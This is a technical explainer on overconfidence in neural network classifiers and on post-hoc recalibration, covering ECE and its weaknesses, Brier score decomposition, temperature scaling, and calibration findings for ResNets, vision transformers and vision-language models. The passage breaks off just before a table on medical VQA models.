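# Overconfidence in Deep Neural Network Classifiers and Post-hoc Recalibration

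## What does it mean for a classifier to be overconfident, and how is it measured?

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for instance photographs of skin marks into "melanoma", "mole" and "wart". With each answer it outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A classifier is overconfident when its scores are higher than its accuracy on the inputs that receive them, and underconfident when they are lower. Engineers can often reduce this gap after training, without changing the network, through post-hoc recalibration. They fit a small correction on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training) and apply it to every output.

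The gap between confidence and accuracy starts to matter once somebody acts on the score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a network with low confidence in its answer should pass the case to a doctor. Suppose a clinic sets the skin classifier to warn the physician whenever the score is below 0.90, on the understanding that a diagnosis scored 0.95 is wrong 5 times in 100. If those diagnoses are really wrong 12 times in 100, more than twice as many of these errors as planned reach the physician without a warning. The large networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident in the same way.

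### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the total:

softmax for class k = exp(logit of class k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

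The softmax function converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.67.

Nothing in this arithmetic ties 0.67 to how often the network is right. Double the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the prediction stays the same while the confidence rises to 0.87. Whether either number deserves the name of a probability is an empirical matter, and the test is calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

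P(prediction correct, given confidence p) = p.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Calibration applies to groups of predictions, so a single wrong melanoma prediction scored at 0.8 does not show that the classifier is miscalibrated, just as one dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

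A test set of a few thousand images will rarely contain two predictions with the same score, so nobody can check the condition at each score. The usual solution is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

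The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the skin classifier makes 100 predictions at just three scores (a constructed example again):

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
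|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 22 | 0.733 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.055. Here no bin is underconfident, so the ECE equals the difference between average confidence (0.835) and overall accuracy (0.78). In general the two differ because the ECE formula takes absolute values. This discards the direction of the error, so an underconfident classifier could also have an ECE of 0.055. The direction matters for a warning system, where one fault leads to missed warnings and the other to needless ones. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the absolute error exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part, and this split would be worth reporting more often.

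### The top class and the whole vector

Calibration as described so far considers only the largest softmax value and ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give the example of two classifiers in a car that receive the same image. Both output 0.9 for "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other assigns it to "animal". Calibration of the top class does not distinguish between these outputs, although the difference matters to a driver. Full calibration is stricter and requires that, among all inputs that receive a given vector of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions.

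A classifier can meet the weak condition without meeting the strict one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class classifier whose top score is always 0.6 and which is right 60% of the time. Its scores for each class, taken separately, are also calibrated. Yet when it outputs 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the true frequencies of the three classes are 0, 0.7 and 0.3.

A related failure affects warnings more directly, because users see the predicted class next to the score. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier predicts one disease for one patient and a different disease for another, both with a score of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Their average accuracy is 60%, so the top-class score is calibrated even though it is badly wrong for both patients. Gupta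 and Ramdas found a milder version in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Among predictions scored between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545 almost exactly, but it was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

Full calibration would rule all this out, but it is hard to measure with more than a few classes because no test set can cover all the possible probability vectors. Most published figures are therefore for the top class only. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) partly justify this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, showing that for squared error and log loss, the calibration error of the top class is a lower bound on that of the whole vector. A large top-class error therefore implies a large error for the whole vector, but a small one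 does not rule it out.

### Why ECE is a weak measure

ECE is unreliable even for the top class alone, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a simple example in which a bin holds equal numbers of predictions at 0.35 and 0.65, and the true rate for both is 0.5. Every score is off by 0.15, but the average score is 0.5, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE.

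In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any choice of bins, they construct worst-case data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale that ends at 1. They also tested a recalibrated image network on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

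Adding bins is only a partial remedy because test sets are finite, so each bin then holds fewer predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a bin with ten predictions at 0.8. Exactly eight correct answers is the most likely result, but it happens only about 30% of the time. Seven or nine correct counts as a gap of 0.1, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. The average measured gap is nearly 0.10, even though the true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it drops to about 0.01. So wide bins lower the measured error and sparse bins raise it, and the analyst sees only the net result. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) treats the number of bins as a choice of resolution for this reason, since adding more bins only weakens the signal once they are fine enough to resolve the miscalibration.

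The effect of the number of bins varies in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. The model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the stated confidences were a few round values such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers at once. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared recalibration methods for networks that label every pixel of an image, and found that the ranking of the methods held steady from 20 to 50 bins, probably partly because there are so many pixels. Researchers can check whether their results depend on the number of bins by reporting ECE at several bin counts.

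Better estimators reduce the difficulty of measuring ECE but do not remove it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a known impossibility result for the squared version of ECE. If a classifier's scores can take any value in some interval around c, then for every estimator there is some data distribution on which its average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 when c is one half. The bound does not shrink as the test set grows, because accuracy at a score of 0.8137 could differ wildly from accuracy at 0.8138 and no finite sample would show it. The paper's proposed estimator, rankECE, sorts the predictions by score, computes each residual (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the score), and averages the products of neighbouring residuals. Chance errors in separate cases tend to average out, while a gap between accuracy and score that neighbours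 share contributes its square. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared error, and it comes close when accuracy changes smoothly with the score, which is a mild assumption for ordinary classifiers.

The worst problem with ECE is that it can be zero for a useless score, and a perfect estimator would not fix this. Forecasters have long known about the problem. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that an event's overall frequency is always a reliable forecast but hardly an informative one. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated.

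Chidambaram and Ge tested this observation on a widely downloaded vision transformer (a more recent type of image network) with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet. They fitted several recalibrations on 10,000 images and tested them on another 40,000. The untreated network had an ECE of 9.42%. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, reduced it to 2.59%. They also tried a deliberately trivial method, replacing every confidence score with the network's average accuracy on the 10,000 images. This reduced the ECE to 0.18% and left the predicted classes, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. Judged by accuracy and ECE, the two figures that many papers report, it was the best method tested. But it would make a warning system useless, because a constant score triggers a warning on every case or on none.

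### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians have long used scoring rules, which assign a loss to each pair of forecast and outcome. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the true chance of the event, the average loss is lowest when the forecast equals that chance. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an average loss of only 0.30, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

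The Brier score uses the squared difference instead, and it is proper. So is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the classifier gives score r to a group of predictions and a fraction q of them is correct, the average squared error in the group is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on r, and it is zero when r equals q. Its average over all predictions is the classifier's calibration error. This measure squares the gaps between r and q, while ECE takes their absolute values, so the two numbers are on different scales. The second term is zero when the predictions at a given score are all right or all wrong, and largest when half are right. Its average is the refinement error, the loss that remains because right and wrong answers, or more generally different classes, share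 the same score. Sanders split the Brier score this way in 1963, and Bröcker extended the split to every strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of classes.

Some refinement error is unavoidable, and some arises because the score omits useful information in the input. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates the two with an example in which half of all cases have a 0.9 chance of the event, half have a 0.1 chance, and the classifier gives every case a score of 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 is unavoidable, since the outcome would be uncertain even if the type of each case were known. The other 0.16 arises because the input contains information about the type that the score omits.

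The Brier score and log loss reveal how poorly the constant score performs on the vision transformer. Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.2273 to 0.2195, whereas the constant score raised it to 0.2751 and more than doubled the log loss.

These Brier scores compare the whole probability vector with the true class. When there are many classes, scoring only whether the top prediction was right can mislead, as Chidambaram and Ge show with a classifier that is always wrong. Given 1,000 classes, it puts its highest probability, barely more than 0.001, on an incorrect class each time. Because its confidence is tiny and its accuracy is zero, its right-or-wrong score is close to 0, the best possible value, while its score on the whole vector is close to 1. The right-or-wrong score is relevant to deciding when to warn, which depends on whether the top prediction is right, but it does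 not measure how good the classifier is.

### What a post-hoc map can change

A post-hoc map uses only the classifier's output, so two patients with the same output get the same new output, however different their photographs were. This is the intuitive reason why no such map can lower refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any proper rule, a classifier's refinement error equals the lowest average loss that any map of its outputs can reach. The calibration error is the loss that the best map would remove. Suppose a map h recalibrates the classifier. By the same result, the new refinement error is the lowest average loss reachable by applying a second map g after h. But applying h and then g is itself one map of the original outputs, so the original minimum already covered it, and the new minimum cannot be lower. It can be higher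 if h merges distinct outputs, because no later map can separate them. If h keeps distinct outputs distinct, as temperature scaling does, refinement error does not change.

The skin classifier's 100 predictions show both cases. Treat the observed accuracies as the true rates, and score each prediction as right or wrong:

| Map applied to the scores | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
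|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.95, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.055 | 0.0038 | 0.1595 | 0.1633 |
| Each score to its own accuracy (0.88, 0.733, 0.60) | 0 | 0 | 0.1595 | 0.1595 |
| Top two scores merged (0.825, 0.60) | 0 | 0 | 0.1635 | 0.1635 |
| One score for all (0.78) | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |

The three maps are equally good by ECE, but only the first improves the Brier score. Merging the two upper scores removes all the calibration error but makes the Brier score very slightly worse than before, because the classifier can no longer separate the cases with 88% accuracy from those with 73%.

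So when a frozen classifier's Brier score falls after recalibration, the fall must come from calibration error, since the other part of the score can only have stayed the same or grown. For this reason, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) rank recalibration methods by this fall in *CalArena*, a large benchmark. They prefer the Brier score to log loss because log loss becomes infinite if a classifier gives the correct class probability zero. They also note that binned ECE favours recalibration methods that use binning.

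This argument holds only for the same classifier before and after recalibration, because a different network may have a lower Brier score through better refinement alone. The comparison also requires fresh test examples, since a flexible enough map can lower the loss on the data used to fit it by memorising noise. Even on fresh examples, a slight fall may be luck if the test set is small. The size of the fall also doesn't show how much calibration error remains. Temperature scaling lowered the vision transformer's Brier score by 0.0078, so its original calibration error was roughly that much or more, as a better map might have lowered the score further.

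## Are large networks overconfident, and why?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that most of the modern neural networks they tested were overconfident. These networks were much deeper than those in use in 2005, when Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks' probabilities were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Because of that earlier result, the accepted view for some years was that neural networks needed no recalibration.

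### The 2017 measurements

Their main comparison is between a five-layer LeNet, designed in 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet, designed in 2016. Both networks sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The table gives the results for both networks and four other results from the same tests.

| Network | Dataset | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.85% | 0.11 |
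| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.48% | 0.25 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | House numbers | 2.0% | 0.44% | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet made fewer errors, 28 per 100 images against 45, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Across the study, ECE was typically between 4 and 10% for both image and text classifiers. It was below 1% on only two datasets, the house numbers and a set of news articles, and the networks rarely made mistakes on either.

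The last column helps to compare easy tasks with hard ones. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. ECE then cannot exceed the error rate, and the ratio of ECE to error rate is the share of errors not reflected in the confidence scores. The 110-layer ResNet has an ECE of only 4.6% on CIFAR-10. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence corresponded to fewer than 2 errors per 100 images, but it made 6. By this ratio, the gap between the old network and the new one is about as wide on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, although their raw ECEs differ much less on CIFAR-10.

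LeNet and ResNet differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also tested depth and width separately in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. They varied the depth while keeping 64 filters per layer, then varied the number of filters while keeping 14 layers. ECE grew substantially with both, though even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training so that each layer receives inputs in a stable range, and it helped make very deep networks practical. In tests on a six-layer network, it slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration at every learning rate tried.

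The fourth series varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the setting with the best accuracy. An engineer who chooses the penalty by accuracy, as most do, therefore uses too little for the best calibration. By 2015 the best ImageNet networks used a tenth of the weight decay of their predecessors.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, and they could not explain how batch normalization affects the scores. The factors they varied separately had also changed together in practice, because batch normalization made deep networks trainable and seemed to make weight decay unnecessary. They did propose a mechanism that explains a good deal.

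### How log loss inflates confidence

Engineers usually train classifiers by minimizing the log loss on the training examples. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so minimizing it with unlimited data would produce calibrated scores. Miscalibration starts when a network is large enough to classify nearly all its training examples correctly.

A constructed example with two classes shows why. Let m be the margin, the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class. The confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The log loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) on a correct prediction and larger by exactly m on a wrong one. Suppose the network classifies all training examples and 80% of new examples correctly, with the same margin on every example.

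| Margin m | Confidence | Log loss on training examples | Log loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.513 |
| 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

The training loss keeps falling down the column as the margin grows. Its slope is −(1 − confidence), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the training algorithm can always reduce the loss a little by making the logits larger. On new examples, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where confidence equals the true accuracy of 0.80. Beyond that margin, the increasing loss on the 20% of answers that are wrong outweighs the decreasing loss on the rest.

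If the network had got 1% of its training examples wrong, the training loss would also have had a minimum, at a confidence of 0.99. So training calibrates the network in this example to its accuracy on the training set, which is 100% for a network that has memorised that set.

None of this necessarily reduces accuracy, and the later stages of training can even improve it. Suppose accuracy on new examples rises from 80% to 82% while the margin grows from 1.39 to 4. The log loss on those examples still rises from 0.50 to 0.74.

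When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, test error and test log loss both dropped sharply after 250 passes through the training data, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth. Log loss then rose again while error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. In their words, the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". In *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues plotted a similar rise in test log loss for networks that classify newsgroup posts and film reviews.

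Temperature scaling changes only the size of the logits, so it can test whether their size is the problem. It lowered the trained 110-layer ResNet's test log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, but LeNet's only from 1.664 to 1.656. Before scaling, the ResNet's log loss was only slightly lower than LeNet's, although the ResNet made 17 fewer errors per 100 images.

Three of the four experiments fit this account well. Depth and width make it easier to classify every training example correctly, and weight decay penalizes the large weights that large logits require. The batch normalization experiment fits less directly, perhaps only because batch normalization makes the training set easier to learn.

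### Overconfidence without memorisation

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that even a model too small to memorise its training data can be overconfident. The paper studies logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network. The model multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds up the products to get a logit, and converts the logit to a probability with the sigmoid function, the two-class version of softmax.

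The analysis assumes favourable conditions, in which the labels follow a logistic model and the number of training examples n is much larger than the number of features d. Even so, when n and d are both large, the fitted model is overconfident at every score between 0.5 and 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth.

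Noise in the fitted weights causes the overconfidence. A fitted logit is high partly because the class really is likely for that input and partly because errors in the weights happen to raise it. The true logit is therefore lower on average, and it varies among inputs with the same fitted logit. In a constructed example, inputs with a fitted logit of 2 have a score of 0.88, but their true logits average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A logit of 1.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The variation lowers the average probability further, because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, and so inputs with true logits below 1.8 lose more probability than those above it gain. The true frequency of the class is then about 0.85, compared with the score of 0.88.

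In simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size, and more of it with fewer examples. They then fitted logistic regression to 25,000 real images from five CIFAR-10 classes and again found it overconfident. Replacing the real labels with artificial ones drawn from a logistic model made it even more overconfident, so a mismatch between model and data cannot explain the overconfidence.

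The theorem assumes training without any penalty on the weights, and the paper notes that a penalty will generally reduce the error. The theorem also depends on the shape of the sigmoid. Bai and colleagues designed a different curve, which steepens before it flattens, and showed that it produces underconfidence, but the effect was weak and appeared in simulation only at scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Any curve that rises towards 1 must flatten somewhere, so in this theory no classifier can be underconfident at every score. When a real network is broadly underconfident, something else in its training must be responsible.

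In logistic regression each input feature has one weight, so adding parameters also means adding input dimensions. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two by analysing a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, which they could widen without changing the inputs or the number of training examples. With almost no penalty on the weights, the network was always overconfident. Overconfidence was worst near the width at which the network could just classify every training example correctly, where predictions made with 0.75 confidence were right only half the time. Beyond that width, adding parameters improved calibration.

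This is the opposite of the trend that Guo and colleagues found with width, and how the penalty is chosen may matter more than width. When Clarté and colleagues set the penalty to minimize the error rate, the network was overconfident at every width. When they set it to minimize log loss, calibration was much better, and the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it got wider. The first result agrees with the 2017 weight decay experiment, in which the best setting for accuracy was too weak for calibration. The analysis by Clarté and colleagues shows that size alone does not determine whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but it used artificial data and a first layer that never learns, so it gives little indication of how large these effects are in a deep network.

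### Vision transformers and their contemporaries

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would worsen as networks grew. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Some were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Most earlier image networks, including LeNet and ResNet, are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image.

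The prediction failed. One large vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% on ImageNet and an ECE of 1.7%, and a smaller one had 19.4% and 1.0%. The 152-layer ResNet of 2017 was worse than either on both measures, at 22.3% and 5.5%. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins where the earlier study used 15, which if anything should have raised their ECE figures. Most of the newer networks were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images.

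Within a family, larger networks still tended to be more accurate and slightly less well calibrated, a weaker form of the old trend. Even this trend calls for caution, because in the BiT family of ResNets, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks had higher or lower ECE than the others. The number of bins could explain a difference of half a percentage point between two good networks, but not the difference between 5% and 17% in the 2017 comparison.

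The amount of data used for pretraining (training on a large general dataset before fine-tuning on the task at hand) made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of the smaller network was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. Longer pretraining lowered the error rate of a larger BiT network from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%, as we would expect from the log-loss account.

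Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture explained the remaining differences in calibration, because the two best-calibrated model families did not use convolutions. Later results suggest that this explanation does not hold in general.

One family in the study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. It was also the only one of the main families trained with label smoothing, which changes the targets that the network learns from. In ordinary training, the target probability for the labelled class is 1. With smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

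With label smoothing, a network can't keep lowering its training loss by making its logits ever larger. The log loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly the smoothed target probabilities, which requires the labelled class to have a logit about 9.1 above the rest, and a larger gap increases the loss. A network that has fitted all its training images in this way gives each of them a confidence of about 0.90. If it gives similar new images the same confidence and classifies 97% of them correctly, it is underconfident by 7 percentage points.

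Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets with different amounts of label smoothing and found that more smoothing lowered confidence. They concluded that smoothing lowers confidence scores overall, much as raising the temperature would, but is not tuned to make confidence match accuracy.

### Recent networks that are underconfident

Underconfidence is no longer an exception among the most recent image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared established networks (a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) with the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images.

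On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094 (9.4% in the units used above), while the older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Unlike the networks studied in 2017, the newer networks were underconfident, as their reliability diagrams lie above the diagonal. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to 23 expected errors per 100 images, compared with the 14 it made. The pattern held with 25 and 50 bins and with other measures of calibration error.

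This kind of error is easy to remove as long as the network is used on the same kind of images. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested it on the rest. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the older vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1, so dividing the logits by it makes them larger in magnitude and raises the confidence scores.

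The cause of the newer networks' underconfidence is unknown. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and training methods such as data augmentation as possible causes, but did not test them separately. The older vision transformer was also pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so a large pretraining set is not enough by itself to cause underconfidence. A convolutional network and two transformers are all underconfident, so the choice between those designs cannot be decisive either. Training methods are therefore the most likely cause, and label smoothing is known to lower a network's confidence.

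### What happens when the images change

Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on 97 variants of ImageNet. Of these, 95 apply one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog or compression, at one of five levels of severity. The other two contain new photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains natural images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

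A distribution shift of this kind usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. The older networks showed the familiar pattern of ECE rising steadily with the severity of the corruption. ECE fell for the newer networks because they were underconfident to begin with, and the shift brought their accuracy down closer to their confidence. Compared with ImageNet, ECE on ImageNet-V2 was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, the calibration of the older networks got much worse, that of the newer ones stayed roughly the same, and ConvNeXt's improved a little.

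This is not evidence of a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in their underconfident EfficientNets, which they described as biased towards a high level of shift. The scores of such networks suit difficult images but are too low for ordinary ones. When temperature scaling was used to remove the initial underconfidence, the networks' ECE rose with corruption, as it did for other networks.

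Recalibrating an underconfident network on clean images can therefore do harm, because it removes a margin that protects against overconfidence on degraded images. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77% on clean images, and temperature scaling raises the confidence to 86%. If blurring the images lowers the accuracy to 65%, the original confidence might average 67%, close to the accuracy, while the recalibrated confidence averages 77%, 12 points above the accuracy. (The figures for blurred images are invented for illustration.)

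EVA behaved this way in the tests. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The more elaborate recalibration methods also made its calibration worse at both levels. Recalibration even raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A, and it helped the ResNet and the older vision transformer on both. The gains make sense because lowering an overconfident network's scores also helps under shift, even if it does not lower them enough.

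After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift. However, recalibrating an initially underconfident network on clean data could make its calibration under shift worse.

### Medical images

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes of similar size, and medical datasets rarely look like that. Hekler and colleagues took four networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet, vision transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT) and fine-tuned each on four medical tasks:

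| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Pneumonia on children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | 2 |
| Pigmented skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal disease on optical scans | 109,309 | 4 |

Training began with only a new final layer and then extended to the whole network, with smaller changes to the early layers. This procedure is common in medical imaging, so the results are probably closer to what a clinic would see than the ImageNet figures are.

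The ranking changed on all four tasks, with the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, both more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The age of the design did not matter. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in standardised medical images, which is plausible but untested. Minderer and colleagues' suspicion that networks without convolutions are better calibrated does not hold for these tasks.

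Recalibration was also less dependable. It helped about as much on the skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less on the other three tasks.

The researchers then applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including black corners and stray lettering like those in real clinical photographs. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. An underconfident network's ECE should have fallen at first, as it did for the same designs on ImageNet, so fine-tuning had apparently removed most of the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet came from how the networks were trained, in particular from extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from their architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption, and BEiT's rose the least.

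The underlying network's published calibration error on ImageNet is therefore almost no guide to the calibration of the skin classifier from the earlier examples, because fine-tuning can change the size of the error and probably its direction.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input, and people increasingly use them as classifiers by asking them which of several answers is right. Researchers have measured these models' confidence in at least three ways, and the results are not interchangeable. They read the probabilities the softmax assigns to the words of the answer, ask the model to state its confidence in words, or repeat the question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

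The softmax results are mixed. Minderer and colleagues tested CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet labels, and its softmax scores were well calibrated for a model of its accuracy.

A model that writes out its answers can be far more overconfident. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about photographs and used the average probability of the words in each answer as its confidence. The confidence stayed at about 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct. Because the confidence barely varied, it is useless for deciding when to warn that an answer may be wrong.

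Erol also found apparent extreme underconfidence in SmolVLM2, a much smaller model, but the result is weak evidence that the model is too cautious. When writing captions, SmolVLM2 had an ECE of 0.431, with 92% of the captions counted as correct. The test of correctness was very lenient, since a caption passed if it shared a single content word with the reference. The confidence scores measured how predictable the wording was, and long captions have a lower average probability because many of their words could easily have been different.

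The direction of miscalibration is clearer when models state their confidence in words. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models from early 2025 to answer questions about images and say how confident they were. The table shows results for five of these models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, and MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams.

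| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

Most of the models were heavily overconfident. GPT-4.1 solved 43% of the MathVision problems with an ECE of 0.535, which implies an average confidence of about 96% if it was overconfident throughout. The exception was o3, which was trained to use images in its step-by-step reasoning, though even o3 had an ECE of 0.242 on another set of mathematical problems. Comparing OpenAI's models cannot show why o3 was better calibrated, because they differ in many undisclosed ways. Xuan and colleagues credit its reasoning, but o1 also reasons at length and was much worse calibrated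 than o3 at a similar accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

Calibration also depended on whether the question was presented as an image or as text. On a benchmark that presents the same content both ways, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text. Most of the other models also had a higher ECE with images, several by a wider margin.

Medical questions give much the same picture. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight openly available models from three families on questions about medical images, mostly radiology. Their main measure was agreement, for which they sampled 20 answers to each question. All eight models were overconfident. The three sizes of Qwen3-VL show how little scale helped:

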